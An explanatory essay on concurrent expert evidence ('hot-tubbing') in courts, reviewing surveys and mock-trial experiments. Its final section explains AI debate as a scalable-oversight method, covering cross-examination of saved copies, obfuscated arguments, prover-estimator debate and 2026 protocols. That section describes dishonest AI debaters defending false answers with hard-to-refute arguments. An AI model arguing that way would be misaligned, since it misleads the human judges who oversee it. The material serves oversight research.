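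The pilots and surveys agree less about whether concurrent evidence saves time. Most of the Australian tribunal's members saw no difference in hearing length, while participants in Manchester usually thought the trial had been a little shorter. The time saved depends on how many experts there are, how long they would otherwise have talked, and whether the lawyers repeat the questions afterwards.

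The results differ on whether concurrent evidence reduces partisanship. In the Australian study, 21 of 26 responses reported more objective evidence, but two of the three Manchester judges saw no effect. The procedure alone does not easily explain this difference. Australian compensation cases may have had more room for improvement, as Downes noted a common complaint that the same doctors always appeared on the same side. The Australian members may also have given favourable ratings because their own tribunal had chosen to promote the reform. The studies do not show which explanation is right, because nobody measured how far the experts' opinions favoured their clients before and after the session.

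Downes found that lawyers broadly liked the procedure, but Edmond, who interviewed lawyers in the same state a few years later, found that on average they did not. Differences between the cases may explain some of this, since a barrister gives up less in a short claim about a back injury than in a large commercial dispute. The interviewer may also matter, since lawyers who regularly appear before a tribunal might be more candid with an academic. Edmond found that barristers tended to object to changes at the trial and solicitors to changes before it, so each group was most critical of the changes that affected its own work.

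Experts generally favoured joint sessions in Edmond's interviews, in the tribunal study and in Manchester. They liked being able to explain an opinion fully instead of answering yes or no. This helps if a lawyer would have cut off an important qualification, but it also gives a fluent expert more time to defend a bad opinion. No survey of experts can distinguish these two effects.

Even in Australia, many of the people giving these opinions have used concurrent evidence only a few times. KordaMentha's *ABA Concurrent Evidence Practices* (2021), a survey carried out with the Australian Bar Association, found that over 60% of participants had more than 15 years' experience in their current role, but over 60% had been involved in concurrent evidence fewer than ten times. Most were comparing it with a traditional procedure they knew much better.

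### Whether the experts' meeting does the narrowing

Supporters usually credit "concurrent evidence" with narrowing disputes, but the phrase covers both the experts' meeting before the hearing and their joint session in front of the judge. The research in Western Australia reported savings of time and cost for the two steps together. A court could order the meeting and then hear the experts one at a time, so it matters which step produces the benefits.

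Suppose the two hydrologists in the flood case disagree on ten points in their reports. They settle six at their meeting, list the other four in the joint statement, and settle one more in the joint session in court. Someone who compared the reports with the end of the trial would say that concurrent evidence had settled seven disputes, although the joint session settled only one. To separate the effect of the meeting from that of the session, the court would have to count the disputes in the reports, in the joint statement and after the session. None of the four studies published all three counts.

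Individual cases suggest that experts often narrow their differences mostly when they meet. In 2005, Downes heard a challenge to a plan to import eight Asian elephants for the zoos in Melbourne and Sydney. Two of the 16 experts were in different parts of Britain. One was head of wildlife at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and the other directed an association of zoos. They could meet only by telephone, far from the lawyers, but they produced several pages setting out where they agreed and disagreed.

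When they testified by video link the next day, the first expert began by summarising the document and the second said she agreed with his summary. They had therefore identified most of their points of agreement and disagreement at the meeting, before the session started. The main dispute left for the hearing was about the benefits of importing elephants, which was close to the question the tribunal had to decide.

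In *Gangemi* (2005), a Western Australian planning case that Edmond describes, the tribunal asked two experts during the hearing to confer about what a piece of land could be used for. They agreed on every issue in their field and drew up a plan together. They also gave evidence side by side, but the tribunal attributed their agreement to the consultation.

Joint sessions have sometimes failed to narrow the disagreement between experts. In *Rezk* (2005), a compensation case before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, two experts gave different diagnoses. The session clarified parts of the disagreement, but neither expert changed his diagnosis, and the tribunal still had to choose between them. In *Perpetual Trustees v Ford* (2008), the judge wrote that the session had shown how unlikely the experts were to agree on important issues and had turned into "an interdisciplinary brawl". Both sessions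 might still have been useful, since a judge needs to understand a disagreement that the experts do not resolve.

Meetings between experts can also fail. In *Synergy Environmental Planning* (2005), the experts could not agree on an accurate record of what they had said to each other. A concurrent session sometimes reveals problems that went unnoticed in the meeting. In *Cassimatis*, the two risk experts discovered in court that they had been answering different questions.

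The Manchester pilot gives a rough idea of the effect of the courtroom session alone. English courts could already order experts to meet and write a joint statement in conventional trials, so participants who compared the hot tub with their usual experience were probably rating mainly what happened in court. Most praised how easily they could compare the experts. One judge also said the session had allowed him to narrow issues quickly, but in the boundary case the parties had settled some of the issues before the trial. A solicitor in that case thought the joint statement had also helped with the comparison.

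The steps may also affect each other. Experts who know they will have to defend their disagreements side by side have a reason to drop the weak ones at the meeting. A solicitor in the cargo case thought the procedure had focused attention on the expert evidence before the trial. If so, attributing the disputes settled at the meeting to the meeting alone would understate the session's effect.

Some supporters think the experts' meeting is the part most worth standardising. KordaMentha's *Concurrent Evidence Survey Experts perspective* found many ad hoc approaches in its survey responses and recommends a more uniform procedure with a required meeting. Edmond's interviewees were less keen on meetings, about which they were somewhat more ambivalent than joint sessions, and they doubted that they could substantially reduce disagreement in either. If experts narrow their disagreements mostly in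 the meeting, the judge cannot see whether a weak analysis survived.

### Satisfaction and correct decisions

In 24 of 26 responses, tribunal members said that concurrent evidence had improved their decision-making. They said it had identified the areas of disagreement and made the technical issues easier to understand. This is good evidence that deciding felt easier, but it doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate, because a member who understood both doctors and then believed the wrong one would have given the same answer.

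A survey of a tribunal's confidence could show a large improvement even if the tribunal made as many mistakes as before. For example, a tribunal might hear experts one after another in 100 cases, decide 70 correctly and feel confident in 50. If it then heard 100 similar cases with concurrent evidence, it might again decide 70 correctly but feel confident in 90. The parties might even be worse off, because a confident judge has less reason to look for an error.

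Conversely, a joint session might reveal a serious difficulty that neither report mentioned, leaving the judge less certain and the decision harder to write. That session would score badly on most of the questions in these surveys.

A better test would need some evidence of the right answer from outside the hearing. The tribunal could have given a sample of its files to independent doctors who did not know the outcome, and asked them whether the opinion it preferred was sound. Those doctors could also be wrong, especially where the discipline was divided, but their judgement would not depend on how clearly anyone had spoken at the hearing. Downes mentions no such check in his accounts of the study.

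One expert whom Edmond interviewed thought courts focused on time "because its measurable, rather than a measure of quality". Opinion surveys have a similar appeal because participants can answer them as soon as the case ends.

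## What controlled experiments found

A real court hears a case only once, so nobody can see how the same dispute would have gone under the other procedure. A researcher can stage a mock trial in two versions, one with sequential evidence and one with concurrent evidence, and randomly assign participants to them. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike except for the procedure. Random assignment also avoids the selection problem in the pilots, where tribunal members and judges chose cases that seemed to suit a joint session.

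The researcher can also put a deliberate mistake in the testimony and measure whether it changes anyone's opinion. For example, an expert might claim that a drug works because patients recovered after taking it, without comparing them with similar patients who did not take it.

Few researchers have tested hot-tubbing in controlled experiments. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) reported that no empirical studies of its use in the United States were available. In an article that year, Greene and Gordon asked whether hot-tubbing could improve jurors' understanding and use of expert testimony. By then Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist at John Jay College in New York, had run three experiments on the procedure, one each with experts, lawyers and mock jurors.

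Of the three experiments, only the one with experts appears among the journal articles in Kovera's CV (2025). Her project report, reproduced on the research grant database Grantome, covers all three but gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The results for lawyers and jurors therefore deserve less weight.

### Whether experts become less partisan

In the experiment with experts, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to assess whether the mental state of a man accused of taking part in a bank robbery left him criminally responsible. The researchers sorted participants by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to act as traditional experts for one side, experts for one side in a hot tub, or court-appointed experts.

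The hot-tub experts wrote a joint report before they testified. All participants rated the defendant's responsibility after reading the evidence, after writing their reports and after testifying in a mock courtroom. Perillo and colleagues expected the traditional experts to become more partisan over time and the hot-tub experts to become less so.

The prosecution's experts rated the defendant as much more responsible than the defence's experts did, whichever procedure they followed, and the ratings did not change significantly over time. The two sides' average ratings were 1.87 standard deviations apart (effect size *d* = 1.87, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.67). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would put the average prosecution expert's rating above those of about 97% of the defence experts.

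The two procedures also led to similar written reports, and the testimony differed very little. This is evidence against the claim that experts moderate their opinions when they know they will have to defend them beside a colleague. It also counts against the idea that writing a joint report brings their opinions closer together, though two experts can agree on many details and still disagree about the final answer.

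The average ratings of the hot-tub and traditional experts in the study were almost identical, with an effect size of 0.04. (The confidence interval presumably runs from −0.64 to 0.71, although the published abstract omits the minus sign.) This doesn't show whether the hot tub narrowed the gap between the two sides, because the overall average would stay the same if the prosecution's experts became more lenient and the defence's experts equally more severe. The better evidence is that the gap appeared under both procedures.

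The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Of the 93 people who gave the first rating, 52 completed a report and 48 testified. If those 48 were evenly divided, each of the three conditions had 16 people, eight leaning towards each side. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed the effect even if hot-tubbing had halved the gap. The experts also had no real reputation at stake. Experts who expect to face the same judge and rivals again might behave differently.

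According to the project report, the court-appointed experts were less biased than the experts in either of the other groups, and their earlier leanings towards the prosecution or the defence did not influence their ratings. Kovera suggests court appointment as one way to make American trials fairer. The result does not refute Downes's objection that, in a divided discipline, choosing the neutral expert may decide the case.

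### Which experts lawyers would hire

Some supporters hoped that lawyers would choose less partisan experts for a hot tub, while Edmond suspected that they would seek experts who would not make concessions. To test this, Kovera told lawyers at random that they were preparing for either a traditional trial or one with concurrent evidence. The lawyers read about the defendant's mental state and rated the résumés of six possible experts, who varied in expertise and apparent bias.

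Under both procedures, the lawyers found the highly biased experts the most desirable, but when they had to choose one, 56% hired the expert with strong credentials and little bias. Neither the procedure nor the side they represented affected whom they hired. These results support neither prediction, but the lawyers chose from résumés and could not interview anyone. A lawyer who wants a witness who performs well beside a rival would probably want to meet the candidates first.

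### How mock jurors responded

Kovera's experiment with jurors produced the most favourable result for hot-tubbing. People eligible for jury service watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant claimed to be insane. Different groups saw versions that varied in whether the experts testified traditionally or concurrently, whether they used simple language or jargon, which side's expert had better credentials, and how strong the evidence for insanity was.

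When the experts testified traditionally, the jurors tended to follow the one with better credentials, regardless of how strong the evidence was. In the concurrent version, credentials had no effect on their judgments. This may be because jurors can compare two experts' claims more easily when the experts discuss the same issue together, and so rely less on credentials.

The hot tub removed a distraction, but Kovera did not report that it made jurors better at telling strong evidence from weak. Jurors responded to the strength of the evidence under both procedures, and she reported only that concurrent evidence did not interfere with this. The trial was also a re-enactment, so the experts could raise only the points in the script. The experiment tested how people respond to a hot tub, but left open whether real experts in a hot tub would find and expose a flaw in testimony.

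Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, found less benefit. They also used an insanity case, which they presented to 150 people from a jury pool. They compared concurrent testimony with traditional testimony, and court-appointed experts with experts hired by the parties. Concurrent testimony did not improve the jurors' comprehension. Neither the procedure nor who hired the experts affected the verdicts. The jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected their comprehension, opinions of the experts and verdicts.

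Jurors did find the experts who favoured the defence more credible when they testified concurrently. Credibility ratings can't show whether the format helped jurors recognise a sound opinion or made a weak one more convincing. The finding does show that changing the format can help one side's expert more than the other's without changing the verdict.

### How being hired changes an opinion

The gap that Perillo and colleagues found could arise because lawyers select experts who already favour their side, or because experts shift towards the side that hires them. The experiment did not separate these explanations, since each side's experts appear to have favoured that side already.

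Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated these causes in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They had already seen opposing experts in real trials give the same sex offenders different risk scores, but lawyers had chosen those experts. In the experiment, they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

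The participants believed the consultation was real. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, they first received rigorous training on the instruments. Each then met a lawyer who pretended to hire them for the prosecution or the defence, chosen at random, and who hinted at future paid work. Everyone received the same four files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The effect sizes ranged up to 0.85, at which the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts would. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, their prior leanings cannot easily explain the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said he was surprised "by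 how easy it was to find".

Adversarial allegiance is therefore partly an effect of being hired, and it can appear even when experts follow detailed scoring rules. But the researchers found strong evidence of it "among some forensic experts", not all, and the effect was smaller on some measures than on others. A later experiment, described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, found that allegiance did not always affect how experts processed evidence. Its researchers thought allegiance might be more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed, perhaps because an obvious mistake leaves less room for interpretation.

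Murrie and Boccaccini also surveyed their participants afterwards. All agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. They tended to blame colleagues unlike themselves, so older clinicians suspected younger ones, and public-sector clinicians suspected those in private practice. This makes the null result for hot-tubbing less surprising, because a rival's presence can deter only exaggeration that the expert is aware of.

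### Sensitivity and general scepticism

Even if experts remain partisan, an opponent's criticism might help the judge or jury recognise bad evidence. To test this, researchers need to show people both a sound and a flawed version of the testimony. The invented ratings below show why. They are the average scores, out of ten, that mock jurors might give the quality of an expert's study.

| What the jurors do | Sound study | Flawed study | Difference |
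|---|---|---|---|
| Hear no criticism | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Hear criticism and distrust all experts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hear criticism and recognise the flaw | 7 | 4 | 3 |

In both of the last two rows, criticism reduces the rating of the flawed study from 7 to 4, so a researcher who tested only that version would conclude that the criticism worked in both cases. Jurors who also mark down the sound study have become sceptical, while those who mark down only the flawed one have become sensitive to quality. Scepticism may make decisions worse, because a party with good evidence loses as much credibility as one with bad evidence.

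Levett and Kovera used a written trial transcript to test whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flawed research. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research and whether the prosecution called an expert in reply. Some of the opposing experts criticised the research methods directly and others did not. Jurors who read either kind of reply became more sceptical of experts in general and gave more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed.

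Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three further studies, using materials that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again produced scepticism. She also tried several improvements, which showed some potential but needed more research.

Jurors seem to draw conclusions from the mere fact that experts disagree. According to Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, an opposing expert brings to mind the ideas that experts are "hired guns" and that the scientific community has reached no consensus, and these ideas accounted for the scepticism. Hot-tubbing might weaken the impression that there is no consensus, because the experts begin with a list of what they agree on, or it might strengthen that impression by making their disagreements more vivid. The published experiments on hot-tubbing do not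 report which happens.

An opposing expert can help jurors more by explaining a flaw well. In an experiment by Jones and Kovera, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in a study and show how these undermined its conclusions. Kovera reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that this helped jurors make better-informed decisions. The result suggests that courts should consider how an expert explains a flaw as well as whether an opponent is present to point it out, and that a few sentences of reply in a hot tub may not be enough.

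### Which flaws cross-examination can reveal

Hot-tubbing needs to be compared with good cross-examination, which can already expose weak analysis when experts testify sequentially. Austin and Kovera found in 2015 that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise the problem with a study that lacked a control group. This is the clearest success for cross-examination in these experiments, but the flaw is fairly easy to explain, because the lawyer only has to ask how the expert knows that the result would not have occurred anyway.

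Some jurors can notice a missing control group without help. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave participants either a sound study or one with a single flaw: no control group, a confound (a second factor that could explain the result) or experimenter bias (a researcher's expectations influencing the result). Only the missing control group lowered participants' ratings of the evidence. Even so, participants rated the defendant's guilt higher when the study without a control group had been published than when it had not.

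Cross-examination has been much less useful for subtler problems. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, Austin (2013) showed mock jurors a simulated trial about an intelligence test. In one version the test was sound, in another the person giving it might have biased the result, and in a third its measurements were not very consistent. Some jurors heard a lawyer or judge ask questions designed to explain the flaw, while others heard an uninformed cross-examination.

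The informed questions did not help jurors evaluate the test, whoever asked them. This matters for hot-tubbing because its supporters expect a judge's questions to be clearer than a lawyer's. According to the project report on Grantome, the jurors could generally recognise which version of the test they had seen. They noticed the information but did not give the evidence less weight because of it. Hearing about a flaw in court may therefore not be enough to make jurors discount the evidence.

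Lawyers may also fail to ask the right questions. Austin had 95 lawyers read about the same intelligence test and write questions for the expert. They rated the test lower when it was inconsistent, but did not write questions that would reveal the inconsistency. They did not rate it lower when it was biased, though some wrote questions that would have exposed the bias. An opposing psychologist giving evidence concurrently might point out flaws that the lawyers' questions miss. Kovera summarises earlier research in which experts identified flaws when asked to testify against someone whose research was poor.

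Some experimental evidence supports the claim that a fellow expert knows where to look for flaws. The harder task is persuading someone without the same training that the flaw matters.

### What carries over to a judge sitting alone

Kovera's experiment used jurors, but most real hot tubs take place before a judge, and Australia does not use the procedure in jury trials, according to the Civil Jury Project. A judge has usually read the reports beforehand, can ask questions and must give reasons for preferring one expert. Judges might therefore rely less on credentials than the jurors did, and if so, a hot tub would have less of that reliance to correct.

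However, even experienced judges may fail to recognise bad science. In the intelligence-test project, 111 judges read the same materials as the lawyers. They were as likely to admit testimony based on the biased or inconsistent test as testimony based on the sound one, and they did not rate the sound test more highly. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff had found much the same in 2000, when judges considered a psychologist's study for a sexual harassment case. The judges were just as likely to admit the study when it lacked a control group, contained a confound or allowed for possible experimenter bias.

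Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, likewise warn that judges as well as jurors may have trouble understanding expert evidence and resolving conflicts between experts. But the judges in the experiments were deciding from written materials whether to admit evidence. They had not heard a rival expert criticise it and could not question anyone. The experiments show that judges need help with scientific evidence, but not whether hot-tubbing would provide it.

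The findings about experts should apply more directly, because the same side pays an expert whether a judge or a jury decides the case. But the participants were mainly American mental-health professionals assessing offenders or defendants, where much depends on clinical judgement. An engineer measuring the depth of floodwater has less freedom to favour a client. Perillo and colleagues also did not test whether a code of conduct like Australia's changes the effect of hot-tubbing.

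Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which judges heard the same expert dispute, with a planted flaw, under both procedures. Such an experiment could use the two valuers, with a cash flow that wrongly omits repair costs in half the trials and correctly includes them in the rest. The valuers would have to question each other freely, because a script would determine in advance whether the mistake came up. Suppose judges who heard sequential evidence rated the sound valuation 7 and the flawed one 6. If judges rated them 7 and 3 after a hot tub, the procedure would have made them more sensitive to the mistake. If they rated them 5 and 4, it would only have made them more sceptical of both valuations.

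## How cross-examination between AI debaters works, and how far a hot tub resembles it

A judge who hears two hydrologists has to choose between people who know more about floods than the judge does. Researchers who train AI systems have a similar problem. They often train a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which works badly once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, who could know much less than either of them.

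### The debate game

Both systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", where lying means arguing for something false. If the claim holds, a system that argues for false answers will lose more often, so training should favour true ones. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

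Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only the point about passports, instead of comparing everything about the two places. If the first debater had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, it should have lost for abandoning its answer. Irving and colleagues note that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk.

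They also worked out what debate could achieve in theory by replacing the human with a judge that can do only quick calculations and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. With a single adviser, such a judge can check only answers that come with a short proof. If it hears two debaters who play perfectly, it can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

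Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below a million. When it splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, at least one of those counts must also be false. The opponent picks a false half, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. This works only if the opponent can always tell which half is false.

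### Questioning an earlier copy

A team at OpenAI tried debate in 2019 with people playing the debaters. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but confusing physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

In the early debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore introduced a stricter format. Each argument has two to four claims, the opponent objects to one of them, and the next round deals only with that objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

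Ambiguous words then became the main problem. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the tub need not overflow. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning protected the part under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

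Cross-examination between AI debaters is meant to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can choose the statement and write a question about it, up to 200 characters long.
3. The saved copy answers in up to 200 characters. It has no record of anything said after the original statement.
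4. The opponent may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

All of this happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). After one round, the dispute has narrowed to the debater's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It gets five by counting the three primes up to 5 and adding two more "between 5 and 10".

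The trick relies on the ambiguity of "between". If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total is wrong. If the range excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime in it. Without cross-examination, the debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks, then include 5 to defend the count or exclude it to defend the addition.

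The opponent therefore asks a saved copy to define "between 5 and 10" with mathematical symbols. The copy cannot tell which part the opponent will attack, and it answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The opponent then attacks the count, and the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition instead. If the copies had given different answers, the opponent could have shown the judge the contradiction.

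Researchers can't save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes for human debaters. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer can go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. In the other, each debater has a teammate who waits outside, reads the debate only up to the original statement, and then answers the question. The team had not yet tested the second version. A commenter on the write-up warned that, in a variant of it, an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would answer differently.

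### What the added power depends on

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains every problem in PSPACE and, most computer scientists believe, many more. Even checking a proposed solution to a problem in NEXP may take time that grows exponentially with the length of the question.

The write-up sketches the reasoning and links to a separate proof. Some arguments refer to things far too large to show the judge, such as the entire contents of a computer's memory at every step of a long calculation. A debater can describe these only vaguely and could easily change the description later. But the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater for any single digit at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a document that the debater fixed at the start, which the opponent can look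 up one entry at a time.

The claim assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the opponent can predict how the copies will answer. The second assumption is plausible if both debaters are copies of the same AI system, but then each debater needs to give answers that match those of its own copies and that its opponent, which is the same system, cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues thought that the game therefore had no equilibrium (no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change) and that training might be unstable.

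The assumption of unlimited computing power was the more serious problem. Elizabeth Barnes found an example when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, suggested one pipe would squirt further. She thought this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and under the rules, an argument that the opponent cannot fault counts as correct.

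### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often do this deliberately. They called the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters can tell the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps, and so few false ones, that neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number, the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor in either the lower or the upper half of the possible range. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If the range is halved ten times and the honest debater picks a half at random each time, it has about one chance in a thousand of ending up with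 the part that contains the smaller factor.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They worried more about the physics problems because, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. The debater finds a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, argues for it with further claims of the same kind, and continues. This leaves the mistake somewhere in a large tree of plausible statements.

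Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, on the step where the debaters disagreed most, one was roughly 100% confident and the other roughly 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

Cross-examination between AI debaters catches a debater that changes position, but it does not solve this problem. A debater that cannot locate the mistake has no need to change anything, so its copies can answer every question consistently. Barnes and Christiano concluded that once the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify.

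*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a full argument written out for a person to follow may be far longer than the calculation the AI system used, and too long for the system to produce. Debate was attractive because people hoped that checking a small part of such an argument would be enough to trust the rest.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their method, the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

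Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and the conclusion almost no chance. The prover picks a claim and says 90% is too low, and a person checks the claim. The prover's reward is the difference between the estimate and the truth, so it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The claim is true nine times out of ten, so on average the prover gains nothing (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). The estimator can therefore defeat this obfuscated argument by honestly admitting its uncertainty.

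However, an estimator could use the same doubts against a true argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two assumptions to show that an honest prover can win. One is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question its argument raises. The other is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in individual claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

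Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to reverse it, so ρ is about 4. In the argument with ten necessary claims, one false claim is enough to make the conclusion false. If exactly one is false, and each has a 10% chance of being that one, the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 10.

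If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even though its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false argument, since the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The protection against false arguments does not require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number must stay small. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

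The paper gives empirical science and legal arguments as examples of arguments that are likely to be stable, because both combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems right when a dozen documents support the same conclusion, but it is less convincing when a claim has several necessary parts. In *Halverson v Dobler*, the patient had to show both that the failure to obtain an electrocardiogram was negligent and that it caused his injuries, and failure on either point would have defeated the claim.

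### Two protocols from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure for the same kind of problem. After one debater breaks its argument into claims, the opponent can show that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors, in which case the first debater loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a claim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

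If a debater counts 66 of 99 studies as supportive and the majority claim is false, a study picked at random from the 66 has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With three such levels of argument, the chance of ending on a false statement is at least one in 64. That is low for a single debate, but about 190 debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability, whereas checking every statement at the bottom level would take almost a million checks. If only 50 of the 99 studies were supportive, one error would reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore do not allow the debater to rely on such an argument.

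Li and colleagues prove that this works for each individual question, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if questions to the judge are its only source of information about human judgement, so sensitive arguments remain a problem for this whole approach. The results also assume that the judge answers the final question correctly.

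*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that borrows from mediation and is closer to a hot tub. The AI systems look for the central point of disagreement, acknowledge what is valid in each other's arguments, and narrow the dispute step by step, much as experts do when they write a joint statement. The paper proposes this because a false argument can win a debate by being more persuasive. However, a cooperating system may also concede a point on which it was right.

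### A hot tub and an AI debate compared

Neither Barnes and colleagues' write-up nor the follow-up discusses expert evidence in court, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments only as an example of stability. The comparison below is therefore an analogy between two sets of rules, not a result from their research.

| Feature | Hot tub | Cross-examination between AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
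| Who asks | Usually the judge, then the lawyers; the other expert if the judge allows it | The opposing debater |
| What the answerer remembers | Everything so far, including the experts' meeting | Only what came before the statement in question |
| What fixes an earlier position | The expert's report and the joint statement | The saved copy, which can answer new questions |
| Reason to be accurate | A duty to the court, although one side pays the fee | A reward for winning |
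| Cost of conceding | No formal penalty | Giving up the main answer means losing; giving up a smaller point may not |
| Judge's role | Questions the experts, decides every issue and gives reasons | Reads the transcript and decides one narrow point |
| Skill of the two sides | Can differ widely | Equal if both are copies of one system |
| Repetition | One trial | Many debates during training |

The biggest difference is what the person or system answering the question remembers. Suppose that in a hot tub, Valuer B asks Valuer A whether his "cash flow" is before or after repairs. By then A can see why she is asking and can choose the meaning that suits him, which a copy of him from the day he finished his report could not do.

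The joint statement partly holds A to his earlier position, because he cannot easily disown a document he signed. But he signed it after learning where B disagreed, and it covers only the points one of them thought to raise. In England, the judge will not normally hear what A said at the experts' meeting, so the court may miss a change in his wording between the meeting and the trial.

A closer equivalent is an old document, such as last year's report in which A used a higher rate for a similar building. He wrote it before he knew about the present dispute, so the argument could not have influenced it, just as it could not influence a saved copy's answers. Lawyers use such documents in ordinary cross-examination. In this respect, cross-examination between AI debaters is more like the traditional procedure than a hot tub, although the questioner understands the subject, as in a hot tub.

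The AI version also lets the questioner choose which answers the judge sees, whereas a judge in court hears every answer. If an honest copy answers a question ten times and words one answer badly, a dishonest opponent could quote only that one.

Courts tell experts to be impartial, and supporters of hot-tubbing hope that a colleague's presence will help them do so. AI debate deliberately makes both sides partisan, so it can work without impartial debaters, but only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. If false answers are just as easy to defend, the reward will train systems to argue for them more persuasively. An expert who cares about the duty to the court at least has a reason to stop defending a false answer.

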